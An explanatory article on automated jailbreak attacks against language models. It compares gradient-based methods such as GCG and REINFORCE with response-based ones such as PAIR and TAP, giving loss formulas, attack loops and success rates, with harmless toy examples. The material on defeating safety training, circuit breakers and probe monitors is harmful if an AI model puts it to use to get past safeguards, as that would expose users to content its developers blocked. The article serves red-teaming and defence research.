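# Gradient feedback and response feedback in automated jailbreak attacks

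## How automated jailbreak attacks use feedback

An automated jailbreak attack is a program that repeatedly changes a prompt until a language model complies with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The feedback signal is the information the program uses to determine which changes helped. Some attacks use gradients, which anyone with the model's weights can compute. Others use only the text of the model's responses. The choice of signal affects who can run an attack, how much it costs and how often it works.

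A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which inevitably includes harmful material. Developers then fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights further until it refuses harmful requests. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a safety guardrail. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an after-the-fact repair of a model that can still produce harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the refusal and elicits that content. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, mostly by setting up scenarios that misled the model.

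People are still very good at jailbreaking models. In a competition that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Attacker Moves Second*, more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario. But large-scale human testing is expensive, and testers vary in skill. The work also exposes them to a lot of toxic text. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) give this exposure as a reason to automate the work. Developers want to find vulnerabilities before anyone else does, and they can train on what they find. *CHASE* (2026) describes a system that collects successful attacks and uses them to harden the model under attack.

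Independent testers instead need measurements. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported for the UK AI Security Institute that every frontier model could still be jailbroken, although the time needed had risen for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A search that runs the same way each time helps testers track such a figure across releases.

### Tokens, loss and gradients

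A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. One run of this computation through the network's layers is called a forward pass. To produce a reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

These probabilities allow an attacker to put a number on how close the model is to complying. Take a harmless toy case: a chatbot whose developer has trained it to refuse to write limericks. The attacker picks an opening that would signal agreement, such as "Sure, here", and computes how probable it is. Suppose that it consists of two tokens, that the model gives the first a probability of 0.02, and that it gives the second 0.5 once the first is in place. The opening then has a probability of 0.01. The token-forcing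 loss is the negative logarithm of that figure, about 4.6. For a chosen opening y₁, y₂ and so on, after a prompt x, the general form is:

L(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

Suppose a small change to the prompt raises the first probability from 0.02 to 0.2. The loss falls to 2.3. The chatbot will still refuse nearly every time, so an attacker who sees only replies would probably not notice that the change helped, but one who sees the loss would. Zou and colleagues explain that they use this loss because a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to provide what was requested.

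A gradient shows an attacker which direction to change the input. It lists one derivative for each input quantity, giving the rate at which the loss changes when that quantity changes slightly. A backward pass computes the gradient by working from the loss back through the layers to the input. Developers use the same technique in training to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, which they then adjust, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the prompt. This token gradient has one entry for every vocabulary token at every position, so 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens give 640,000 entries.

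*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to choose which character to change in a news story so that a classifier would assign it a different topic. The classifier, which read text one character at a time, labeled a story about the centenary of Soweto as world news with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made it label the story as science and technology with 95% confidence. To find that change by trial, an attacker would have to run the classifier once for every possible letter at every position. *HotFlip* instead estimated the effect of each possible change using one forward pass and one backward pass. These estimates are inexact because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping one letter for another is a large change.

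### The attack loop

In all of these attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a prompt, receives feedback, and uses it to make the next proposal. In the limerick case, a gradient attack would use the gradient to estimate which token swaps would lower the loss, try some of them and keep the best. An attack that works from replies might receive "I can't write limericks, but I can explain their metre" and respond by asking for a lesson on metre with a worked example. A target call is a request to the target model that returns a reply. A judge, usually another language model or a classifier, then gives a verdict on whether the reply counts as a jailbreak.

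An attack can update the prompt itself, a record of past attempts that an attacker model reads before writing the next prompt, or the attacker model's weights. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) trains the attacker model in rounds, each of which generates attacks, scores them and selects a batch to train on. *Red-TTT* (2026) applies the same kind of training during an attack on a single request. It treats earlier automated attacks as ways of making a fixed number, N, of calls to the target with an attacker model that never changes, whether through independent samples, step-by-step refinement or a branching search.

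Independent sampling is the useful baseline for an attack with feedback because it repeats the attempt without updating it. If the attack does no better than this baseline, the feedback isn't helping. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on classifiers that monitor a model by reading its internal values, reports such a case. An attacker model had ten turns to jailbreak a target model without setting off the monitor, and after each turn it was told whether it had got past the monitor and whether the jailbreak had worked. The researchers ran 100 requests with 20 repetitions each, and the turns with feedback did no better than ten independent repeats of the first turn. If a single try succeeds with probability p, ten independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is already 89% when p is 20%.

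### What the attacker can observe

The possible observations run from the richest access to the poorest.

| Observation | What the attacker receives | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | A derivative for every possible token at every position | White-box |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities of some or all possible next tokens | Grey-box |
| Reply text | The words of the reply | Black-box |
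| Bare verdict | A yes or no, or a single score | Black-box |
| Nothing | No response from the target model during the search | None |

An attacker with the model's weights can also get every kind of feedback further down the table by running the model, reading off the probabilities, generating a reply and passing it to a judge. More access therefore never puts an attacker at a disadvantage, because they can ignore the extra feedback.

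Papers disagree on which attacks count as white-box or black-box. Yi and colleagues classify attacks that use token probabilities as white-box, while Nasr and colleagues count the same access as a type of black-box. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reserves "black-box" for an attacker who sees text but no weights, gradients or logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). A separate grey-box category for attacks that use token probabilities avoids this confusion.

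An attacker can get a verdict in two ways. Usually the attacker has the model's reply and runs the judge on it, so the verdict supplements the text. The judge can also provide more than a verdict. The attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), for example, gets several scores for each reply from one call to the judge. In the other case, a filter sits in front of the model, and the attacker learns only whether the filter raised a flag. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, shows that even this can be enough to get past strong deployed safeguards, using one bit of feedback per query.

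An attacker who gets no feedback from a closed target model has to optimise the prompt on an open substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

### From image classifiers to GCG and PAIR

Researchers used all of these signals against other machine learning systems before anyone applied them to chatbots. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. They distinguished an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector from one who had to train a substitute model on similar data. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked image classifiers in a similar way. For every image they tried, they found a nearly identical one that the network got wrong, and many of these altered images also fooled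 networks with a different design or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single gradient calculation. They shifted every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its derivative, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the handwritten digits altered this way.

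Black-box versions soon followed. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, observed only the labels that a remote classifier assigned. They trained a substitute model on those labels, used its gradients to alter images, and sent the altered images to the original classifier. A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used the classifier's confidence scores instead of a substitute model. They estimated each derivative by slightly raising and lowering a pixel value and comparing the two scores. The results came close to those of the best white-box attack, but the method required many more computations. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 evaluations of the model, whereas a single backward pass computes the same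 gradient. Chen and colleagues made the method practical by updating a few values at a time, starting with those that mattered most.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, used only the classifier's final decision, the least informative signal. Their attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and takes random steps towards the original, keeping a step only if the classifier is still wrong. They scored attacks by how little of the image had to change. Surprisingly, their attack ranked between the two best gradient attacks on all three large image networks they tested.

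Text proved harder to attack than images. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can't make a similarly small change to a token, and a small change in wording can have a large, unexpected effect on a model's behaviour. In June 2023, existing text attacks had little success against chat models with safety training. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) examined whether this was because the models were robust or the attacks were weak. It tested the attacks on cases with a known working prompt, so that any failure would be due to the attack, and concluded that the attacks were weak.

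A month later, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which uses token gradients to shortlist token swaps. It made the open model Vicuna produce the exact target text for 88% of 100 test strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, its closest predecessor. In October 2023, Chao and colleagues published Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, which uses one language model to rewrite prompts based on the target model's replies. It often needed fewer than twenty calls to the target. Much of the later work on automated jailbreaks builds on GCG or PAIR.

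### Access, cost and success

A comparison of the two signals has to cover who can obtain each signal, what resources it takes to use, and how often the attack succeeds. A developer testing its own model mainly needs computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs). An outsider needs calls to the target model, and making many of them can also expose the attacker, as Papernot and colleagues pointed out.

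Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which it succeeds within its budget. Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR at most 90 target calls per request and report an ASR of 88% against Vicuna. That figure means little without the budget, and it also depends on the judge. They compared six candidate judges with the majority view of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4's labels matched the majority view most often, in 88% of cases, but it wrongly counted 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open classifier, misclassified only 7% of them, and Chao and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, although it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The choice is defensible for a cautious estimate, but researchers who use different judges can report quite different ASRs for the same attack.

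Feedback that contains more numbers is not necessarily more useful to an attacker. A token gradient may hold 640,000 numbers and a verdict holds one bit, but the results on images already count against judging them by size. With language models, the gradient estimates how changes to the prompt affect the likelihood of a chosen opening, which is only a proxy for a harmful answer. Those estimates are for tiny changes, while the attacker has to swap whole tokens. A reply of a few dozen words contains far fewer values, but an attacker model can read in it why the request failed and draw on its knowledge of language to write the next one.

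Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the wording directly. But in their own tests, the two approaches performed similarly against one defence, a protective prompt called RPO. Their gradient attack reached an attack success rate of 96%, and their reinforcement-learning attack, which learned from scores, reached 98%.

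## What a gradient tells the attacker

A gradient attack usually tries to lower the token-forcing loss, using the token gradient to guess which changes to the prompt will lower it. The attack can fail because the guess was wrong, or because the model began with the opening the attacker chose but continued harmlessly.

### The token-forcing loss and the token gradient

The token-forcing loss is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with an opening that the attacker chose before the search. Zou and colleagues considered forcing a complete harmful text but decided against it, because a request has many possible answers and a different one may be more likely. A complete text also ties the attack to a single request. Forcing only the first token constrains the reply too little. A prompt that ends by asking for a joke instead will make "Sure" more likely, but the model will then tell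 a joke. Zou and colleagues settled on an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. For the chatbot that refuses to write limericks, it might be "Sure, here is a limerick about a cat".

Before its first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. It normally looks up the embedding as a row in a table, and a lookup has no derivative. But as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) explain in *ADAPT*, multiplying the table by a one-hot vector gives the same row, and multiplication has a derivative. A one-hot vector has a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The token gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector's entries. It describes how the loss would change if the attacker could mix a tiny amount of another token into a position, which no real prompt allows.

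For token v at position t, the chain rule gives

G(t, v) = g(t) · e(v)

Here e(v) is the embedding of v, and g(t) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding at position t. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. One backward pass yields g(t) for every position, and a matrix multiplication then gives a number for every token in the vocabulary. If position t currently holds token u, the predicted effect of replacing u with v is

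predicted change = g(t) · (e(v) − e(u)) = G(t, v) − G(t, u)

The term G(t, u) is the same for every candidate at a position, so an attacker ranking tokens there can ignore it. It matters when comparing positions, because a large positive value makes every swap at that position look better. Consistent with this, *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that over 1,000 iterations of GCG, the swaps that gave the lowest loss usually replaced tokens whose own entry was positive. The gradient therefore also carries some information about which position to change, but GCG doesn't use it and picks positions at random.

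### One step of GCG

GCG usually leaves the request as it is and changes a suffix, a string of tokens that follows it. The program repeats these steps until it succeeds or uses up its budget:

1. It runs the current prompt through the model, computes the loss, and obtains the token gradient with one backward pass.
2. At each position of the suffix, it shortlists the tokens with the most negative entries.
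3. It draws a batch of candidate prompts. For each one it picks a position at random and then a token at random from the shortlist for that position, so every candidate differs from the current prompt by one token.
4. It runs every candidate through the model and computes its exact loss.
5. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

In the earlier example of 20 positions and 640,000 gradient entries, a shortlist of 100 tokens at each position leaves 2,000 possible swaps, and the program might test 200 of them. Each swap, including the one with the best predicted effect, then has roughly a 10% chance of being tested. So GCG uses the gradient to rule out nearly all of the vocabulary, then chooses among the remaining swaps by random sampling and exact testing. The program keeps the best swap it tested even if all of them made the loss worse, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

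Zou and colleagues developed GCG by modifying AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. GCG instead tests replacements across all positions. With the same number of forward passes, GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce the exact target text for 57% of the test strings, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), whose *TROPT* software puts more than 40 published attack recipes into one framework, cite GCG as an example of how much implementation details can change researchers' conclusions.

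GCG and its relatives, a line that began with HotFlip, differ from two other families of attack. Continuous-relaxation methods optimise the embeddings directly and convert the result back into tokens, either along the way or at the end. This conversion can undo much of the optimisation. Zou and colleagues tested two of these methods, PEZ and GBDA, and neither made either model produce any of the target strings. The other family searches using the loss but not its gradient.

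### Why the estimate needs testing

A toy loss shows how a derivative can mislead. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that the loss is

L(e) = (e₁ − 1)² + 2e₂²

The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). The gradient indicates that raising the first number lowers the loss at a rate of 2 per unit and that changing the second has no effect. Three other tokens are available.

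| Embedding of the new token | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| (3, 0) | −6 | +3 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | −3 | +3.75 |

The gradient ranks the token at (3, 0) first, but jumping there overshoots the lowest point of the loss, which is at (1, 0). Only the token at (1, 0) lowers the loss. Switching to the token at (1.5, 1.5) also moves a long way in the second direction, where the loss is flat at the starting point and steep further out. Three forward passes are enough to find the right token, and GCG tests its candidates this way.

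Li, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point about real models in *Faster-GCG*. The prediction leaves out terms that depend on the distance between the old and new embeddings, and these can become large when the new token is far away. Their attack adds a penalty proportional to that distance before ranking the tokens.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *TAO-Attack*. The predicted change depends on both the direction and the size of the step, so a token can score well simply because it is far away. In the toy case, the token at (1.5, 1.5) points 45 degrees away from the best direction but still outranks the one at (1, 0). TAO-Attack shortlists tokens by angle before taking step size into account.

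Candidate tokens still need testing with either correction. Ranking by angle would drop the token at (1.5, 1.5) but keep the one at (3, 0), which is in exactly the right direction but too far away. With a distance penalty, the predicted gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to distance for tokens in the same direction, so the ranking puts either the furthest or the nearest of them first, whatever the best distance is.

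Xu and colleagues tested the direction-first rule on its own against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate rose from 55% to 65%, and the average number of iterations fell from 702 to 620. The success rates in this experiment all differ by multiples of five points, which is consistent with 20 test requests, so the gain may represent just two more successful requests.

### How accurate the gradient is

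*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a token swap, and notes that testing the candidates takes up most of the attack's time. Li and colleagues measured this inaccuracy by comparing the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens with the ranking by true change in loss. They used a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement and is close to 0 when there is none. Over 640 samples it was 0.044. Adding the distance penalty raised it to 0.285, which is still weak agreement.

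The figure of 0.044 covers only tokens already shortlisted by gradient, so the gradient may still be useful. The figure does not show whether the shortlist as a whole is better than a random selection from the vocabulary.

Cardoso and colleagues studied both questions using feature visualisation, which means searching for the prompt that most strongly activates a particular direction in a model's internal values. This uses the same kind of search as a jailbreak but doesn't involve refusals. They took prompts from intermediate steps of GCG runs on the small open model Gemma 2 2B, generated new swaps for each, and recorded which swaps were improvements. Among swaps from the gradient's shortlist, the improvements were spread almost evenly over the gradient ranks. The top ranks accounted for more than their share of the total improvement because they occasionally contained a very good swap. When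 they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary instead, they found more improvements among tokens with high gradient ranks. The gradient is therefore better than chance for choosing a shortlist but poor for ordering it.

The gradient also misses many useful swaps. Cardoso and colleagues generated a second set of swaps from the model's next-token predictions instead of the gradient. Many of the improvements in this set had middling gradient ranks, and some, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom. An attack that combined both sources of swaps and chose its starting prompts more carefully beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 features, while GCG beat a search without gradients on only 56.4%. These proportions may not carry over to jailbreaks, since some of the features respond to a single token and a search gets little feedback until it finds that token.

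If GCG needs only a rough shortlist, a rough gradient should be enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from hidden states, the intermediate values a model computes during a forward pass. This prediction replaced the backward pass, and the rest of GCG, including the exact testing, stayed the same. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B for 50.9% of requests with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones. The figures were 19.4% and 17.2% against Llama-2-7B, and 4.4% and 5.0% against Qwen3-4B. The confidence intervals overlapped in every case, and the attack ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast with predicted gradients.

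Ciosek and colleagues also ran attacks that change the embeddings directly, following the gradient without testing alternatives, and predicted gradients did much worse than exact ones. After ten such changes against Qwen2.5-3B, attacks using exact gradients succeeded on 72.1% of requests, and those using predicted gradients on 18.7%. This suggests that GCG tolerates an inaccurate gradient because it checks each proposal before accepting it. An attacker using predicted gradients still needs the model's weights, both to read the hidden states and to compute the exact gradients that train the predictor.

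Ciosek and colleagues also tried random suffixes, which did far worse than either version of GCG. But they used these suffixes without any search, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the gradient from the value of testing. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient's proposals with uniformly random swaps on Llama 3 8B and kept the testing. Random swaps did consistently worse than swaps from the gradient, so the gradient contributes something beyond testing.

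### A likely opening is not a harmful answer

Even a perfect gradient would only describe the token-forcing loss. Geisler and colleagues give an example in which GCG worked almost ideally. It found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. Similarly, the limerick chatbot might write "Sure, here is a limerick about a cat" and then produce a haiku.

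In *AttnGCG*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) measured how often replies that start without a refusal still fail to meet the request. They scored GCG's results on seven open models with a keyword check, which looked for standard refusal phrases in the first few tokens of the reply, and with GPT-4, which judged whether the reply met the request. The average attack success rate was 74.1% by keyword and 64.3% by GPT-4. The difference came from replies that refused later on or never addressed the request. It varied widely by model. On Gemma-7B the two rates were 90% and 63%, while on Llama-2-Chat-13B both were 47%. The keyword check does not measure the loss itself, but it tests for nearly the same thing, a reply that starts without a refusal.

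An attack can also succeed without reaching a low loss. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG was far better than AutoPrompt at forcing exact strings from Vicuna, but when success required only a reasonable attempt at a harmful request, GCG reached 99% and AutoPrompt 95%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG led by 57% to 3% on exact strings but only by 56% to 45% on harmful requests. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model will often comply well before the attacker has full control over its words. Lowering the loss further can even make the attack less effective. When Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on models not used in the search, success rose during the first half of the run and then declined, although the loss was still falling slightly.

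An attacker with the model's weights can change the loss, because a backward pass can compute the gradient of any quantity that the model computes smoothly from its input. TROPT alone offers 16 losses. Wang and colleagues used one based on attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next. They found that attacks on Llama-2-Chat-7B tended to succeed as the model attended more to the suffix and less to the developer's instructions. Adding a term that rewards attention to the suffix raised the average success rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 64.3% to 70.6%.

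Xu and colleagues went after the harmless continuations themselves. Their attack starts with this loss:

L₁(x) = −log p(opening | x) + α · log p(refusal | x, opening)

The first term is the usual token-forcing loss. The second, with a positive weight α, penalises prompts after which the model is likely to give the opening and then refuse. The program collects these refusals beforehand by querying the target model with random suffixes. Once the model starts to produce the opening, the program switches to a different loss, which penalises the continuation the model has just written in the hope of moving it to another one. The researchers had seen replies that, for example, named a dangerous function and then implemented it safely.

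When they introduced L₁ in their experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate rose from 65% to 100% and the average number of iterations fell from 620 to 261. Ranking tokens better had raised the success rate by only ten points. But when they introduced the new loss, they also dropped the weaker version's template, which made the model describe its own output as harmful.

### Rewarding sampled replies

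All of these losses still need a fixed opening. Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the goal itself. Let R(y) be the score that a judge gives to a reply y, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The attacker looks for the prompt with the highest expected score over all the replies that the model might give:

J(x) = Σ p(y | x) · R(y), summed over all replies y

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, J(x) is the probability that the model gives a harmful reply. The difficulty is to compute a gradient, since nobody can list every possible reply, and the judge only sees finished text. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that dates from 1992, gets around both problems. The derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p, so

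∇J(x) = Σ p(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log p(y | x)

This is an average over the model's own replies, and the program can estimate it from a few samples. For each sampled reply, it computes ∇log p(y | x) as in ordinary GCG, but with the sampled reply in place of the fixed opening. It then weights the result by the judge's score, so it doesn't need the judge's derivative.

With only a few samples, such an estimate is very noisy, so Geisler and colleagues subtract the average score of the other samples from each sample's score. Suppose the limerick chatbot replies with a refusal, a limerick and an essay about limericks, which the judge scores 0, 1 and 0. The refusal gets a weight of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, the limerick gets 1 − 0 = 1, and the essay gets −0.5. Following the gradient now changes the prompt to make the limerick more likely and the other two replies less likely. If all three replies were refusals,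 every weight would be zero and the gradient would give no direction for changing the prompt. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the average, so that the search at least moves away from the current refusals.

Sampled replies will mostly be refusals at first, because a well-trained model almost never complies by chance. The program therefore does not rely on random sampling alone. It uses up to four replies: the affirmative opening, a random reply, the reply the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. Ordinary token forcing is a special case in which the affirmative opening is the only sample and the reward is fixed at 1.

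Geisler and colleagues added this objective to GCG and to PGD, a continuous-relaxation attack, and ran both on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Target model | GCG, token forcing | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, token forcing | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
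| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The success rate improved in every case, though only slightly for PGD on Llama 2. The GCG version used the same judge for its rewards and the final scoring, so it may have exploited that judge's mistakes. The PGD version used a different judge for its rewards and still gained between 5 and 30 points, so such mistakes probably don't explain most of the effect.

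The relative gain was largest against a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Token forcing succeeded for 2% of requests and REINFORCE for 23%. The rate rose to 50% when the program started from harmful replies it had earlier obtained from the undefended model, although this covers only the requests for which it had such a reply. A developer who tested this defence with ordinary GCG would have concluded that it was nearly unbreakable. The standard opening partly explains token forcing's low success rate, which rose to 14% with openings tailored to the model.

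The choice of samples also affected the success rate. On Llama 3 8B, adding a random reply to the affirmative opening left the rate at about 35%. Adding the best harmful reply found so far raised it to 56%, and adding the most likely reply raised it to 73%. In one plotted run, a random reply was harmful at step 7, and by step 17 the most likely reply was harmful as well. The token-forcing loss fell during the early steps and then rose, and from that point the search was optimizing for a harmful reply that the model itself had generated.

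REINFORCE is a gradient attack that depends on response feedback. It uses verdicts on the model's replies to choose which replies to make more likely, and uses the gradient to estimate which tokens would do that.

### Choosing which candidate to keep

GCG uses the loss twice in each step, first to compute the gradient that guides its proposed swaps and then to choose among the candidates it has tested. Geisler and colleagues varied the two uses separately on Llama 3 8B. Random swaps with the REINFORCE objective used for selection beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, so for this model, at least, a better way of choosing mattered more than the gradient. The ordinary token-forcing gradient also worked well when REINFORCE was used for selection. The researchers suspect that GCG tests so many different candidates at each step that how they are proposed hardly matters.

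Xiao (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *TACS* without changing the source of feedback. In Xiao's runs on Llama-3-8B, GCG's loss fell steadily over 500 steps, while the attack success rate stayed low for long stretches and rose in irregular bursts. After about step 350, the loss kept falling but the success rate hardly changed. Xiao attributes this to GCG always choosing the candidate with the lowest current loss, even though that candidate may leave little room for improvement at the next step.

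TACS tests the same kind of candidates but scores each candidate a with a different formula:

E(a) = L(a) + β · L_first(a) − γ · Δ(a)

L(a) is the usual loss, and L_first(a) is the loss on just the beginning of the opening, where refusals tend to reappear. Δ(a) is a gradient-based estimate of how much progress the next step could make from candidate a. β and γ are weights. Because Δ is a rough estimate, the program also computes a reference score without it, and penalises candidates whose full score is much better than their reference score.

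Xiao optimised a single suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200. On Llama-3-8B, GCG reached 20.5%, an improved variant called GJO reached 61.5%, and TACS reached 96.0%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 30.8%, 64.0% and 77.8%. These results are not comparable with those for REINFORCE, which optimised a separate suffix for each request.

Looking ahead explains only part of the improvement. Without the Δ term, TACS still reached 80.5% on Llama-3-8B and 67.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so most of its lead over GCG must come from something else, possibly the extra weight on the first tokens. The evidence for Xiao's broader point is stronger. TACS used only the loss and its gradient during the search, with no judge, so much of GCG's poor performance on Llama 3 came from how it used the loss to choose between candidates.

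## What a response tells the attacker

An attacker without the weights has to work from what the target model writes. A reply can give a reason for refusing, supply part of what the prompt asked for, or show that the model took the request to mean something else. Some attacks pass the full reply to an attacker model, while others keep only a score computed from it.

### The contents of one reply

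In a harmless toy example, a developer has forbidden an assistant to name colours, and an attacker wants it to say what colour a ripe banana is. The judge in *Diagnose Before You Refine* sorts replies into seven stances, and each has a counterpart in this example.

| Stance | Toy reply | What an attacker could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | "I can't name colours." | The model recognised the request and gives a rule as its reason |
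| Refuses and offers an alternative | "I can't name colours, but I can describe the taste." | Which nearby requests the model accepts |
| Deflects | "A ripe banana is soft and smells sweet." | The model answered a harmless reading of the question |
| Restates | "You would like to know how a ripe banana looks." | The model neither refused nor helped |
| Refuses and complies | "I can't name colours, but it matches the third band of a rainbow." | The rule may cover the words but not the information |
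| Complies | "Yellow." | The prompt worked |
| Undetermined | "Banana the ripe of" | Very little |

A bare verdict of success or failure counts both refusals and deflections as failures, although they call for different changes. If the model refuses, the attacker needs to make the request more acceptable, but if it was willing to answer and missed the point, the request needs to be clearer.

The attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* uses these distinctions to judge whether its last change helped and to choose what kind to make next. A judge estimates the probability that the model tried to comply and rates the answer's specificity from 0 to 1, and the reply's score is the product of the two. When a reply complies and beats the best score so far, the program tells the attacker model to improve the answer's specificity or its completeness, whichever is weaker. If the reply doesn't comply or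 doesn't beat the best score, the program switches to a different strategy.

The stated reason is probably the least dependable part of a refusal. The model generates it like any other text, so it may not describe what caused the refusal. The colour assistant might cite its rule when a suspicious phrase in the prompt actually triggered the refusal. An attacker can only check the stated reason by trying another prompt.

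The opening of a reply can also be misleading. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models and had five judge models check every apparent success. Franco then read a sample of the successes on which all five judges agreed. About a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language but went on to supply what the prompt had asked for. The token-forcing loss would rate such a prompt poorly because it measures only how likely the model is to begin by agreeing. A judge that reads the whole reply can catch these cases.

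Some replies contain no text. One of the three models, Fable 5, returned empty replies to 44% of the prompts in the part of the study that covered all three models. An empty reply still yields a verdict, but it gives an attacker model nothing to interpret.

### PAIR

PAIR keeps the whole reply and gives it to an attacker model. Chao and colleagues describe a loop of four steps:

1. The attacker model reads its instructions, which state the goal and include examples of possible prompts and why they might work. It then writes a prompt.
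2. The program sends this prompt to the target model, which replies. The target model doesn't see any of the earlier prompts.
3. A judge reads the prompt and the reply and gives a verdict.
4. If the verdict is a success, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the prompt, reply and verdict to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model writes another prompt.

With each new prompt, the attacker model also assesses in writing how the prompt improves on earlier ones. This makes it reason in words about the last reply before it responds.

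In the toy case, the first prompt might present the banana question as part of a quiz. The assistant replies that it can't name colours but can describe the fruit. The attacker model takes up the offer, and the assistant says the skin matches the third band of a rainbow. The attacker model then asks for the bands of a rainbow in order, as a memory aid. If it had received only verdicts, it would have seen "no" twice and had no clue to ask about rainbows.

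PAIR runs many of these conversations in parallel. In their main experiments, Chao and colleagues used 30 conversations of up to three prompts each, which gives the limit of 90 target calls. The conversations share no information, so a clue found in one can't be used in the other 29. The attacker model writes the first prompt of each conversation before it has seen any reply, so 30 of the 90 prompts in a full run are written without feedback.

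The researchers chose short conversations after testing longer ones. Attacks were most likely to succeed on the first or second prompt, and each further prompt added less. In conversations of more than 50 prompts, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

### TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR so that the program can abandon unpromising conversations and put more effort into promising ones. Their attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning or TAP, also repeats four steps:

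1. For each conversation it has kept, the attacker model writes several alternative prompts.
2. An evaluator, which is another language model, compares each prompt with the original request and deletes those that ask for something else.
3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target model, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. The program keeps the conversations with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, and deletes the rest.

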